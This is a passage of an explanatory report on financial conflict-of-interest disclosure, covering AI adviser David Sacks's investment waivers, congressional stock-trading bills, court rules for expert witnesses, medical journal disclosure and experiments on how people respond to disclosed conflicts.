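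Journalists found the sales in Burr's report and published them in March, while the market was still falling. He said he had relied only on public news. The Justice Department investigated him and three other senators who had traded around that time, and charged none of them. The SEC also closed its inquiry into Burr without taking action. The public learned of Burr's sales quickly because he had to report them, but a trade report cannot show what a senator knew at the time.

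### The criminal conflict rule

Section 208 of Title 18 also makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside organisation that the official helps to run count as the official's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation is wilful. The section does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or judges.

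The matter has to be fairly specific, such as a contract with one company or a rule for a single industry like AI chipmaking. A broad economic policy that affects nearly everyone doesn't count.

Regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. Under long-standing limits, an official could work on a contract while owning up to $15,000 of shares in the companies party to it. For an industry-wide rule, the limits were $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size. The small-holding exemption does not cover stakes in private start-ups, so a venture capitalist who joins the government must usually sell them, stay out of decisions that affect them, or get a waiver.

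The rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosure use different tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) warned that officials may have to list a fund's assets even when the fund is exempt from the conflict rule. Conversely, the Office of Government Ethics' *SF 450 Form and Excepted Investment Funds* (1993) explained that an official who may leave a fund's assets off the report can still break section 208 by working on a matter that affects a company the official knows the fund holds. Private funds that are still buying assets are a particular problem because a new purchase can create a new conflict. The Office of Government Ethics encourages officials who know some of such a fund's holdings to sell their stakes, and often requires nominees to do so.

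Whoever appointed the official can grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the official's work, so the decision is made by someone who wanted to hire the official.

### David Sacks's 449 AI investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while continuing to work at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a category meant for experts who serve up to 130 days a year. Section 208 applies to these employees, and Sacks had hundreds of investments in the industries he advised on.

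*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft, had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. The White House then gave him a waiver, dated 5 March, for his remaining crypto holdings. It covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, so he could work on rules for the whole industry. He received a second waiver that month for his AI investments. According to a memo on those investments, which the White House posted in June, he was selling his stakes in companies such as Meta and Musk's xAI (Axios, 2025).

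In the waivers, the White House called his remaining investments "not so substantial" as to affect his work. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) used the filings to count 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. One waiver labelled only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House wrote in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", though many probably would.

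Neither number measures his conflict well. By 2025 nearly every software company advertised some AI feature, so the Times's 449 must include many whose value depended little on AI policy. But 11 is surely too low if it leaves out companies named after AI. The value of each stake would help more than either count, but the filings did not give values for the stakes he kept. They also omitted the dates he sold the others, so outsiders could not tell whether any had risen in value because of his policies.

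Some of the missing information came out through securities law. Sacks had promoted the GENIUS Act, a law passed in July 2025 to regulate stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Two months later BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers, applied to sell shares to the public, and filings showed that Craft owned 7.8% of it. The Times valued that stake at more than $130 million, based on BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the act "contained no specific benefit for BitGo".

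Sacks's full financial report would have been a natural place to look for the value of his holdings, but it was not publicly available, according to a critical letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee. The public could read the crypto waiver's argument for excusing his conflicts, but nobody outside the government could check its claims.

Sacks and the White House rejected the criticism. Hoffman told the Times that "this conflict of interest narrative is false" and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI company Sacks should sell. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a concern, and had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting interests or received a waiver. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called his insights "an invaluable asset". Sacks called the newspaper a "hoax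 factory" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. He said on his podcast that the job had "cost me a lot of money", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

He may be right about the cost, since selling stakes in fast-growing companies early can be expensive, and xAI became much more valuable afterwards. The ethics office's involvement also supports his case, though Trump had dismissed its Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a pardon in advance. Disclosing values and dates of sale would have settled part of this argument.

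In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) released a letter asking how many days Sacks had worked and whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, reported in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that by July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science and technology advisers.

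### Musk's confidential report

Elon Musk was also a special government employee in 2025, when he led the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House project to cut federal spending and staff. The White House said he would file a financial report confidentially. Ethics officials could read it, but the public and most members of Congress could not.

Whether an official files a public or a confidential report depends largely on salary. The act (reproduced in House Ethics Committee, 2023) requires a public report from a special government employee whose position is above the top ordinary pay grade or pays at least 120% of that grade's minimum. It also covers positions that the director of the Office of Government Ethics judges to be equivalent. A pay test makes sense for career officials, whose pay is a fair guide to their seniority, but it can exempt the richest person in the government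 if he takes no salary, as was the case with Musk.

The public still knew the outline of Musk's interests. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, listed his stakes in Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, the Boring Company and Neuralink. Her office calculated that before Trump took office, Musk's companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement actions, many of which had since stalled or ended. Warren is a political opponent of both Trump and Musk, and her office acknowledged that not every action on its list broke the law. The report also noted Musk's net worth had risen by more than $100 billion since the election, but investors' expectations about his companies could explain much of that.

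Tesla was Musk's only public company, so only his Tesla shares appeared in up-to-date securities filings. SpaceX published its ownership table in May 2026, about a year after he left the government. The table would have been much more useful while he was advising on which federal contracts to cut.

### From disclosure to a ban

Many members of Congress have concluded that disclosure is not enough for themselves. In September 2025 a bipartisan group introduced the Restore Trust in Congress Act, which would make members sell their individual stocks within 90 days of taking office. The bill never got a committee hearing (Griffiths, 2026, *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*). Roll Call attributes the bill's collapse to a demand by Democratic leaders that any ban also apply to the president and vice president.

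Republican leaders preferred a weaker bill from Bryan Steil of Wisconsin. It would stop members, their spouses and dependent children from buying individual stocks but let them keep what they owned. Members could sell if they gave between 7 and 14 days' public notice. The fine for a violation would be $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, plus any gain. On a $500,000 trade, the fine would be at least $50,000, compared with $200 under current law for reporting the trade late.

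The House passed that version by 232 votes to 198 on 22 July 2026, with 13 Democrats in favour. Republicans had attached a requirement for voters to show photo ID, which Democrats called a "poison pill", and the bill did not become law. Steil reintroduced his proposal after Democrats won the November midterm elections. Republican leaders cancelled a vote on it on 1 December because some of their members thought the proposal was too weak.

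Three days later they released a broader version that also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reported that the House was expected to vote on it the following week. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader and probably the next speaker, promised that his party would pass a comprehensive ban in January.

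The requirement that members give notice a week before a sale would be new. Under the STOCK Act, the public may not learn of a trade until six weeks after it happens. Advance notice would let people ask about a sale before it took place.

### Public power

Executives who advise Congress can reasonably object to being treated like these officials. A senator votes on bills, and an official can award a contract or drop an investigation. Sacks helped draft the administration's AI plan and, according to the Times, negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Altman can tell a committee that the government should support fusion power, but he cannot give Helion public money. Members of Congress have to agree with him first, and they can hear from his critics before they decide.

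Officials also hold power on behalf of the public, which pays most of them, and their work often gives them confidential information they could trade on. They accept the reporting rules when they take the job. Witnesses have no public duty to put aside private interests, so section 208 has no natural equivalent for them.

This difference weakens the case for making witnesses list every debt and every asset of a spouse. Senators must publish their holdings, but that alone does not show that a witness should.

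## How courts and medical journals handle interested experts

Executives who testify at a hearing are more like expert witnesses in court than like senators, because they give opinions to people who must decide and who usually know less about the subject. Scientists who publish drug trials have a similar relationship with the doctors who read them. Courts and medical journals both accept opinions from people with financial interests, and have had decades to work out how to get those interests disclosed.

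### The expert's report

In federal civil lawsuits, Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a written report from any expert whom a party hires to testify. It also applies to employees who regularly give expert testimony as part of their job. The other side normally receives the report at least 90 days before trial. It must contain:

- every opinion the expert will give, with the reasons for it;
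- the facts or data the expert considered;
- any exhibits the expert will use;
- the expert's qualifications, including publications from the previous ten years;
- all other cases in which the expert testified in the previous four years;
- the payment for the expert's work and testimony in the case.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2014) quoted the requirements that experts disclose their publications, past testimony and payment in an order about an expert who had not listed all the documents behind her report. These disclosures help the other side look for bias. A lawyer can use the list of past cases, for example, to see whether an expert always testifies for manufacturers and to compare the new opinion with earlier ones. A party that leaves out required information can lose the right to use the expert at trial.

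The list of required disclosures does not include shareholdings, so an expert who owns $1 million of the defendant's stock can write a complete report without mentioning it. The other side has to find out about the stock by asking in front of the jury or through discovery, the stage before trial when each party can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

Judges limit how far these questions can go. In *Morrow v. GreenSouth Equipment, Inc.* (2010), Charles and Flora Morrow sued the tractor maker Deere & Company, which used one of its own engineers, Kirk Ney, as an expert. The Morrows' lawyer asked Ney how much he earned in a year, and Deere's lawyer would not let him answer. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida sided with Deere. The jury could hear that Ney was a full-time employee and therefore had an interest in the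 case. The judge reasoned that the size of his salary would add nothing as long as it was "not tied in any way to the opinions" he gave.

*Morrow* is a trial court order that other courts need not follow. But its reasoning suggests that a committee should care more about an executive's equity than about their salary, because a bill Congress passes can change the value of shares but not a fixed salary. The number of shares therefore affects how much the witness stands to gain.

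### A prison gang and the proof of bias

The leading case on biased witnesses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Abel* (1984). John Abel was on trial for robbing a savings and loan, and an accomplice, Kurt Ehle, testified against him. Abel's lawyer called Robert Mills, who had known both men in prison. Mills said Ehle had told him of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecutor then asked Mills whether he and Abel belonged to a secret prison organisation whose members had to lie for one another. Mills denied knowing of one, so the prosecutor recalled Ehle, who described the gang and said that he, Abel and Mills were all members.

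The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial judge could allow this. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a witness's bias may come from liking or fearing a party, or from self-interest, and that proof of bias is "almost always relevant". A lawyer trying to prove bias can bring in outside evidence to contradict a witness's denial, as the prosecutor did with Mills, but has to accept the witness's answer when trying to discredit the witness in some other ways.

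The Court also allowed the jury to hear what kind of gang it was. If Mills and Abel had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club, Rehnquist wrote, the jury would probably have inferred no bias. The gang's rules were relevant to the "source and strength" of Mills's bias. Similarly, a listener who knows only that a witness "has investments in energy" knows the source of a possible bias but not its strength, because the witness might own $5,000 of a utility's shares or a third of a fusion company.

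### Payment by result

Courts and bar associations generally consider it unethical for a lawyer to pay an expert a fee that depends on winning the case. An expert who will receive $50,000 only if the client wins has a reason to slant the testimony. An ethics opinion from the State Bar of New Mexico quotes the standard commentary that such fees are improper in most jurisdictions.

A founder's equity can create a similar incentive on a much larger scale. Suppose a bill would raise the value of an AI company by 1%. A founder with a $20 billion stake would gain $200 million if it passed. If the founder's testimony made the bill even one percentage point more likely to pass, the testimony would be worth $2 million to the founder on average.

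The comparison has limits. Founders don't receive their shares in return for testimony, and they usually owned them long before the committee's invitation. A founder's advice is also one influence among many on a bill, and a law's effect on a company's value is much harder to predict than a verdict's effect on a fee.

Courts also let people testify when their reward depends on the result. Glenn Tagatz, a professor who specialised in the statistics of employment discrimination, sued his university for discrimination and testified as his own expert. Judge Richard Posner noted in the Seventh Circuit's *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988) that the ban on result-based fees is a rule of professional conduct, and that evidence obtained by breaking it may still be admissible. He thought whoever decided the facts should be able to make allowance for "so obvious a conflict of interest". Tagatz lost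 because his tables showed a difference in pay rises but did not establish its cause.

In *Taylor v. Cottrell, Inc.* (2015), the trial judge excluded the testimony of a medical expert with a possible financial stake in a patient's lawsuit. The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision because an expert's bias and credibility are generally for the jury to judge.

A chief executive who asks Congress for light regulation resembles Tagatz more than a hired expert. Legislators know that the executive wants the company to do well and can allow for it, but they can't allow for a stake in a supplier if they don't know the stake exists. Posner's argument for letting interested people speak depends on the conflict being obvious, so it supports hearing from executives but gives no reason to let them keep less visible interests private.

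### Cheques after the verdict

A lawsuit over hip implants shows how a witness can appear to have no financial interest. In March 2016, a jury awarded about half a billion dollars to patients who had sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary DePuy after needing repeat surgery. Their lawyer, Mark Lanier, had told the jury that two of his experts, the surgeons Bernard Morrey and his son Matthew, were unpaid. According to The Texas Lawbook, Lanier had given $10,000 to a charity for one of them before the trial, and within weeks of the verdict he sent the two surgeons cheques totalling $65,000.

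In *Christopher v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that the concealed payments were sufficient grounds for a new trial. Lanier had offered several innocent explanations, but the judges replied that accepting them would give other lawyers "a blueprint on how to evade Rule 26 with impunity" (reprinted in 600 Camp's *Expert Compensation Disclosure*, 2018). Lawyers could present experts as volunteers and then thank them with large cheques after the trial.

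A rule that covers only money already received would miss this arrangement, as well as the OpenAI shares that the company's board was discussing giving Altman in 2024. The Fifth Circuit could order a new trial when it learned the truth, but Congress has no equivalent remedy for a law it passed after hearing incomplete testimony.

### One share is enough to disqualify a judge

Judges face a stricter rule than witnesses because they decide the case. Under section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, federal judges must step aside if they know that they, their spouse or a minor child living at home have a financial interest in one of the parties. The section defines this as ownership of any legal or equitable interest, "however small". A judge who owns one share of Microsoft cannot hear a case against Microsoft, even if both sides agree. Judges must also keep track of their own investments and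 make a reasonable effort to know about their family's.

Under the section, a judge's money in "a mutual or common investment fund" is not a financial interest in the companies whose securities the fund holds, unless the judge helps manage the fund. The section does not define a common investment fund, so the text does not settle whether a venture fund with a few dozen partners qualifies.

If it does, a judge with $80 million in an AI company through such a fund would have no "financial interest" in the company, while a judge with a single $83 share would. However, judges must also step aside if they have "any other interest that could be substantially affected by the outcome", and an $80 million interest could easily meet that test. Together, the two provisions spare judges from tracking every company in a retirement fund but can still require them to step aside when their interest through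 a fund is very large.

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared judges' financial reports with court records to see whether the judges had obeyed the law. It found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families owned stock (summarised in The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves*). About two thirds of federal district judges had disclosed individual stocks, and roughly a fifth of those had heard at least one such case. After the newspaper contacted the judges, 56 of them began notifying the parties in 329 lawsuits.

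About two thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. This alone doesn't show that the shares influenced anyone, because large companies with good lawyers may win that often before judges who own none of their stock.

The ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?* reports that some of the judges blamed faulty internal procedures, while others said they had not known that a spouse's shares counted or had wrongly assumed that shares in an account run by a money manager were exempt. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged a "serious problem of inadequate ethics training", as quoted in Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. He also pointed out that the 685 cases were less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in the period. That percentage understates the problem, because many of the 2.5 million cases involved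 no company whose shares a judge could own.

Many of the 685 cases were probably honest mistakes. Judges are legal experts with a clear rule to follow and usually only a handful of stocks to remember. If they can overlook one in good faith, an executive with hundreds of investments could too. The newspaper could find these cases only because judges had to file annual reports. Congress responded in 2022 with a law that requires the courts to put the reports online and requires judges to report their stock trades within 45 days.

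### What medical authors disclose

Most leading medical journals ask authors about their finances on a form designed by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list the support they received for the article and any related interests from the past 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, royalties, payment for expert testimony, leadership positions, and stock or stock options. An interest is related if it involves a party that could gain or lose from the article's content, and authors who are unsure are supposed to disclose it. The form covers stock, which the House's witness form and Rule 26 do not.

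Medical journal editors mostly trust the financial disclosures they receive, but since 2014 anyone has been able to check many of them. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report nearly everything of value that they give to doctors, including meals. The companies must also report stakes that doctors and their close relatives own in them, directly or indirectly, except for publicly traded shares and mutual funds. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal health agency, publishes the companies' reports in a free database called Open Payments, and doctors can dispute the entries.

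Researchers had tried such comparisons before the government published any data. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, checked authors' statements against payment records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled from seven drug companies.

Later studies have found very different rates. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* examined 247 American doctors who had written about surgical mesh, which has led to many lawsuits. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covered 683 authors who presented work to a society of American surgeons in 2023 and 2024. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* covered 283 authors from seven countries who had written about drugs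 for inflammatory bowel disease.

| Authors | Interest counted | Authors who had one | Of these, how many disclosed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh researchers | Payments above $100 in total | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Presenters at the surgeons' meetings | A "significant" potential conflict, as the study defined it | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Bowel disease researchers | At least one payment relevant to the article | 116 | 15 (13%), and another 12 disclosed only some payments |

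Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the paid mesh researchers had received between $100 and $1,000 and disclosed nothing, and some may have forgotten a few dinners or thought them too minor to report. The bowel disease study counted only relevant payments, and most authors disclosed those fully.

*Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025) began with the hypothesis that surgeons who don't disclose conflicts have only minor ones. But over two years, 82 of the 165 authors with significant conflicts reported nothing. The paper presents this as 12% of all authors and concludes that most disclosed properly, although most had nothing significant to disclose.

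Open Payments can't be used to check every disclosure either. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* compared orthopaedic surgeons' disclosures, including those about stock, with the database. Its researchers had to leave out company employment, unpaid consulting and board seats because the database has no matching category.

### José Baselga

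José Baselga was chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and a leading breast cancer researcher. In September 2018 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that he had disclosed no industry ties in more than 100 articles published since 2013, about 60% of his output. Open Payments showed that nine companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million over about four years. Most of the money came from the drug company Roche, which paid him for consulting and for his stake in a smaller company it bought.

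Baselga had also spoken favourably in public about two Roche drug trials, whose results many others found disappointing, without mentioning his ties to the company. He said that the omissions were unintentional and that he had disclosed his ties on other occasions. His work on the drugs was public and well regarded, and the payments don't show that his opinion of the trials was insincere. He resigned from the hospital within a week of the report. A few months later the drug company AstraZeneca hired him to run its cancer research.

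The payments to Baselga had been in a public database, Open Payments, for years while journals printed his incomplete statements. Reporters could use the database to prove the omissions quickly once they looked, but it didn't make Baselga disclose or make editors check. It also omitted some of his interests in start-ups, because companies with no product on the market do not have to report to it. A founder's stake in a young AI or energy company would be similarly hard to find in securities filings.

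### The economists' rule

Economists have no equivalent of Open Payments. Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein's *Dangerous interconnectedness* (2012) used public sources such as résumés to study 19 academic economists who belonged to groups that proposed reforms of the financial system after the 2008 crisis. Most also had roles in private financial firms, but they rarely mentioned these roles in their papers or press articles. Reuters had found similar omissions in academics' testimony to Congress.

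An early version of the study circulated in 2010, and about 300 economists then signed a letter asking the American Economic Association to adopt a code of ethics. In January 2012 the association, which publishes several of the field's main journals, announced a disclosure rule. Authors must disclose every interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in the past three years, and any relevant position they hold, paid or unpaid. A party is interested if it has a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject.

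The association also urged economists to follow the same principles when they testify to legislative committees. It can refuse to publish an author who doesn't comply, but it has no such power over a witness. The rule refers to consulting fees, retainers and grants but does not specifically mention shares, so an economist who followed it at a hearing could still leave out a large investment.

### An opponent, time and a record

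Court rules don't need to make experts list their shareholdings in their reports, because the opposing party has a reason and the means to find them. That party may lose millions of dollars if the jury believes the expert, so it pays lawyers to investigate. The lawyers can demand documents and normally question a witness for up to seven hours before trial, while a House member usually gets five minutes. Musk's lawyer had prepared this way when he showed Altman a list of nine companies with the value of each stake.

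Legislative hearings have weaker checks on interested experts than courts do. The minority party can invite critics, and journalists may look into a famous witness. But a critic on the panel can't question the other witnesses or demand their records, and a senator who likes an executive's advice has little reason to undermine it. Committees can subpoena documents, but they rarely do when they are only asking for advice on a bill.

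A committee needs less certainty than a jury because a verdict can take away someone's money, while a hearing by itself changes nobody's rights. Members can also spend months gathering more evidence before they vote. These are good reasons not to put every witness through discovery, which would be slow and expensive and would discourage people from testifying. Without discovery, though, the committee probably won't learn what a witness has left out unless it asks directly.

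An independent record like Open Payments would be harder to build for investments than for fees. A drug company knows which doctors it pays, but an AI company may not know who has money in the funds on its list of shareholders. For an interest like Altman's through Y Combinator, the fund and the witness may be the only ones with the information needed for such a record.

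## Whether disclosure changes what listeners believe

If Altman had told the Senate in May 2025 that he owned about a third of Helion, senators could have given his advice on fusion less weight because he stood to profit from it. His statement would also have gone into the printed record, where journalists, rivals and later committees could have checked it. The prospect of having to disclose the stake might even have led him to avoid the investment.

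When Representative Speier said members should be able to judge a witness's funding for themselves, she had in mind that they could discount the testimony accordingly. Researchers have tested this kind of discounting many times, with students, patients, doctors and ferry passengers. They have found that people often discount too little, and sometimes follow an adviser more readily after learning of a conflict.

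### When silence gives a witness away

An argument in economics implies that a disclosure rule may be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) summarises its prediction that if people can credibly reveal bad news about themselves and don't, others will assume the bad news is true. Economists call this unraveling because one person after another loses the benefit of staying silent.

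Suppose five witnesses have stakes of $0, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million in a bill. Legislators know the amounts but not which witness has which. Each witness can prove the size of their stake and wants it to seem as small as possible.

1. If all five stay silent, members assume that each has the average stake, $20 million. The witnesses with $0 and $10 million look worse than they should, so they disclose.
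2. The three silent witnesses now have an average of $30 million, so the one with $20 million discloses.
3. The last two have an average of $35 million, so the one with $30 million discloses.
4. Only one witness is still silent, and members can work out that this witness has $40 million.

The argument fails if members don't know that witnesses may have something to disclose. They then assume that a silent witness has no stake, so disclosing a stake can only raise their estimate of it. The argument can fail even if only some members are unaware. Suppose one member in four understands what silence may mean, the other three assume it means no stake, and only the witness with no stake discloses. The attentive member estimates each silent witness's stake at their average, $25 million, so the average estimate across members is $6.25 million. Disclosure would raise that estimate even for the witness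 with a $10 million stake, so all four witnesses with stakes stay silent.

Senator Kennedy was probably in the position of the inattentive members in 2023, so Altman's silence about Y Combinator told him nothing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. Players with private information could show it to another player or withhold it. They tended to show good news and withhold bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Legislators rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn what a witness left out. A form that asks about holdings would partly solve this problem, because the witness would have to write something, even if only "none", and a blank would be easy to notice.

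### The coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the classic experiment on discounting, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in more detail. The researchers recruited 147 students. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators.

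The researchers paid some advisers when the estimators guessed accurately and others when the estimators guessed too high. They told some of the estimators about the second arrangement in bold type just below the advice.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
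| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth. When advisers had a conflict of interest, their suggestions exceeded their private estimates by an average of $3.32 if the conflict was secret and $7.10 if it was disclosed. Cain offers two explanations. Advisers may have raised their suggestions because they expected estimators to discount them. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

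When the conflict was disclosed, the advice rose by $4, but listeners discounted it by only about $2.50 more. That increase in discounting was not statistically significant.

The experiment is better evidence about advisers than about estimators. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and even advisers with no conflict undervalued them, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. Individual guesses were further off, though, and the fall in earnings was borderline statistically significant.

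The same three researchers published a similar experiment with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In 2019 Sah, who studies advice at Cornell University, repeated the main part of that experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Sah found little or no sign that the people they advised discounted the advice more or made less accurate estimates, but those people did earn less across the two studies combined.

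A chief executive at a hearing has more to lose by exaggerating than an anonymous student, because critics may be on the same panel and the transcript is public. But reputation may not prevent the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A committee can decline to invite a witness again, but a famous executive probably has little to fear from that.

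The effect of disclosure also depends on what advisers think their job is. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers believed the client should come first and increased it where they believed in looking after themselves. Legislators expect a professor to inform them and a chief executive to argue for the company. If Sah's result applies to hearings, the professor is more likely than the executive to become careful after disclosing an interest.

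Advice can also influence people who have reason to ignore it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students about facts such as the US population, which was then 281 million. They first gave some students a figure of 422 million and others 141 million. They warned some students that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An executive's estimate of a regulation's cost could influence a senator in the same way, even if the senator knows what the executive owns.

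### Pressure to help the adviser

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people may follow advice more after a disclosure while trusting it less. Their first experiment involved 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. One member of each pair picked one of two lotteries after hearing the other's advice. In an earlier test, 98% of people had preferred lottery A, but most of the advisers would win a prize only if their partner picked lottery B.

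When these advisers kept their interest secret, 42% of choosers picked B. When advisers had to disclose it to the chooser in writing, 76% picked B. Choosers who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. The researchers compared the disclosure to a beggar's request, because choosers learned from it that the adviser would lose out if they refused. In a second experiment, with more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share picking the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

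*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a similar test on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket, worth less than $5 on average, for completing a survey. Without advice, 8% took the ticket. The share rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it.

The pressure fell when the adviser was less involved in the disclosure. In a later lottery experiment by Sah and colleagues, 77% of choosers picked the worse lottery after the adviser told them of the conflict. When the researchers disclosed the conflict in a written note, 60% picked it if the adviser knew about the note and 43% if the adviser did not. In another experiment, 71% picked the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 41% stayed with it when they could reconsider in private.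 Some pressure remained in private. Among people whose only choice was private, 42% picked the worse lottery after a disclosure and 12% without one.

Members of Congress are less exposed to this pressure at a hearing. They can learn about a conflict from a form, and they vote long after the hearing ends. Some also gain politically from publicly refusing an executive's request. A private meeting with a senator is more like the experiment, especially if the executive mentions an investment and then asks for help. The effect could be stronger in politics because legislators can be generous with public money, whereas the choosers gave up part of their own prize to be kind.

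### When a conflict sounds like expertise

Sah also describes cases in which disclosure made advisers more persuasive because they seemed more knowledgeable. Researchers studied transcripts of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men they had prostate cancer. Some surgeons said that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients.

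The surgeons had decided for themselves whether to mention the bias, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap. The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon. Of those who heard the surgeon admit to the bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of the rest. The admission increased their trust in the surgeon's expertise.

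Altman's passing mention of Helion in 2025 may have had a similar effect by suggesting that he understood energy. Stating the size of his stake would have made his financial interest clearer, but it might also have made him sound more expert.

Sah recommends giving people a clear disclosure before they hear the advice, so that they have time to think about it. Rose, Sah and Robertson (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested this approach with 1,903 patients at an American hospital. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter about their doctors' financial ties to industry, worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of these patients knew about the conflict, but the letters had no significant effect on patients' trust or on whether they kept their appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed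 their opinion of their doctor.

Sah's explanation is that patients wanted to keep trusting their doctors because it is hard to look for a new doctor while ill. Committees can get a second opinion more easily by inviting another witness. If staff receive a disclosure early enough, they can also check the witness's claims and prepare questions, whereas the patients had a letter but nobody to do this for them.

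### Doctors reading about drug trials

Doctors who read medical research are probably a better comparison for committee staff than people guessing the value of coins, because they have professional training and a written text to assess. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how much a trial's funding affected what doctors believed. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 took part. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in what they said about its funding.

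The internists trusted well-designed trials more, so they were paying attention to the methods. They also had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, even when the methods were equally good. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. However, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) noted that participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. They may have been more sceptical than usual.

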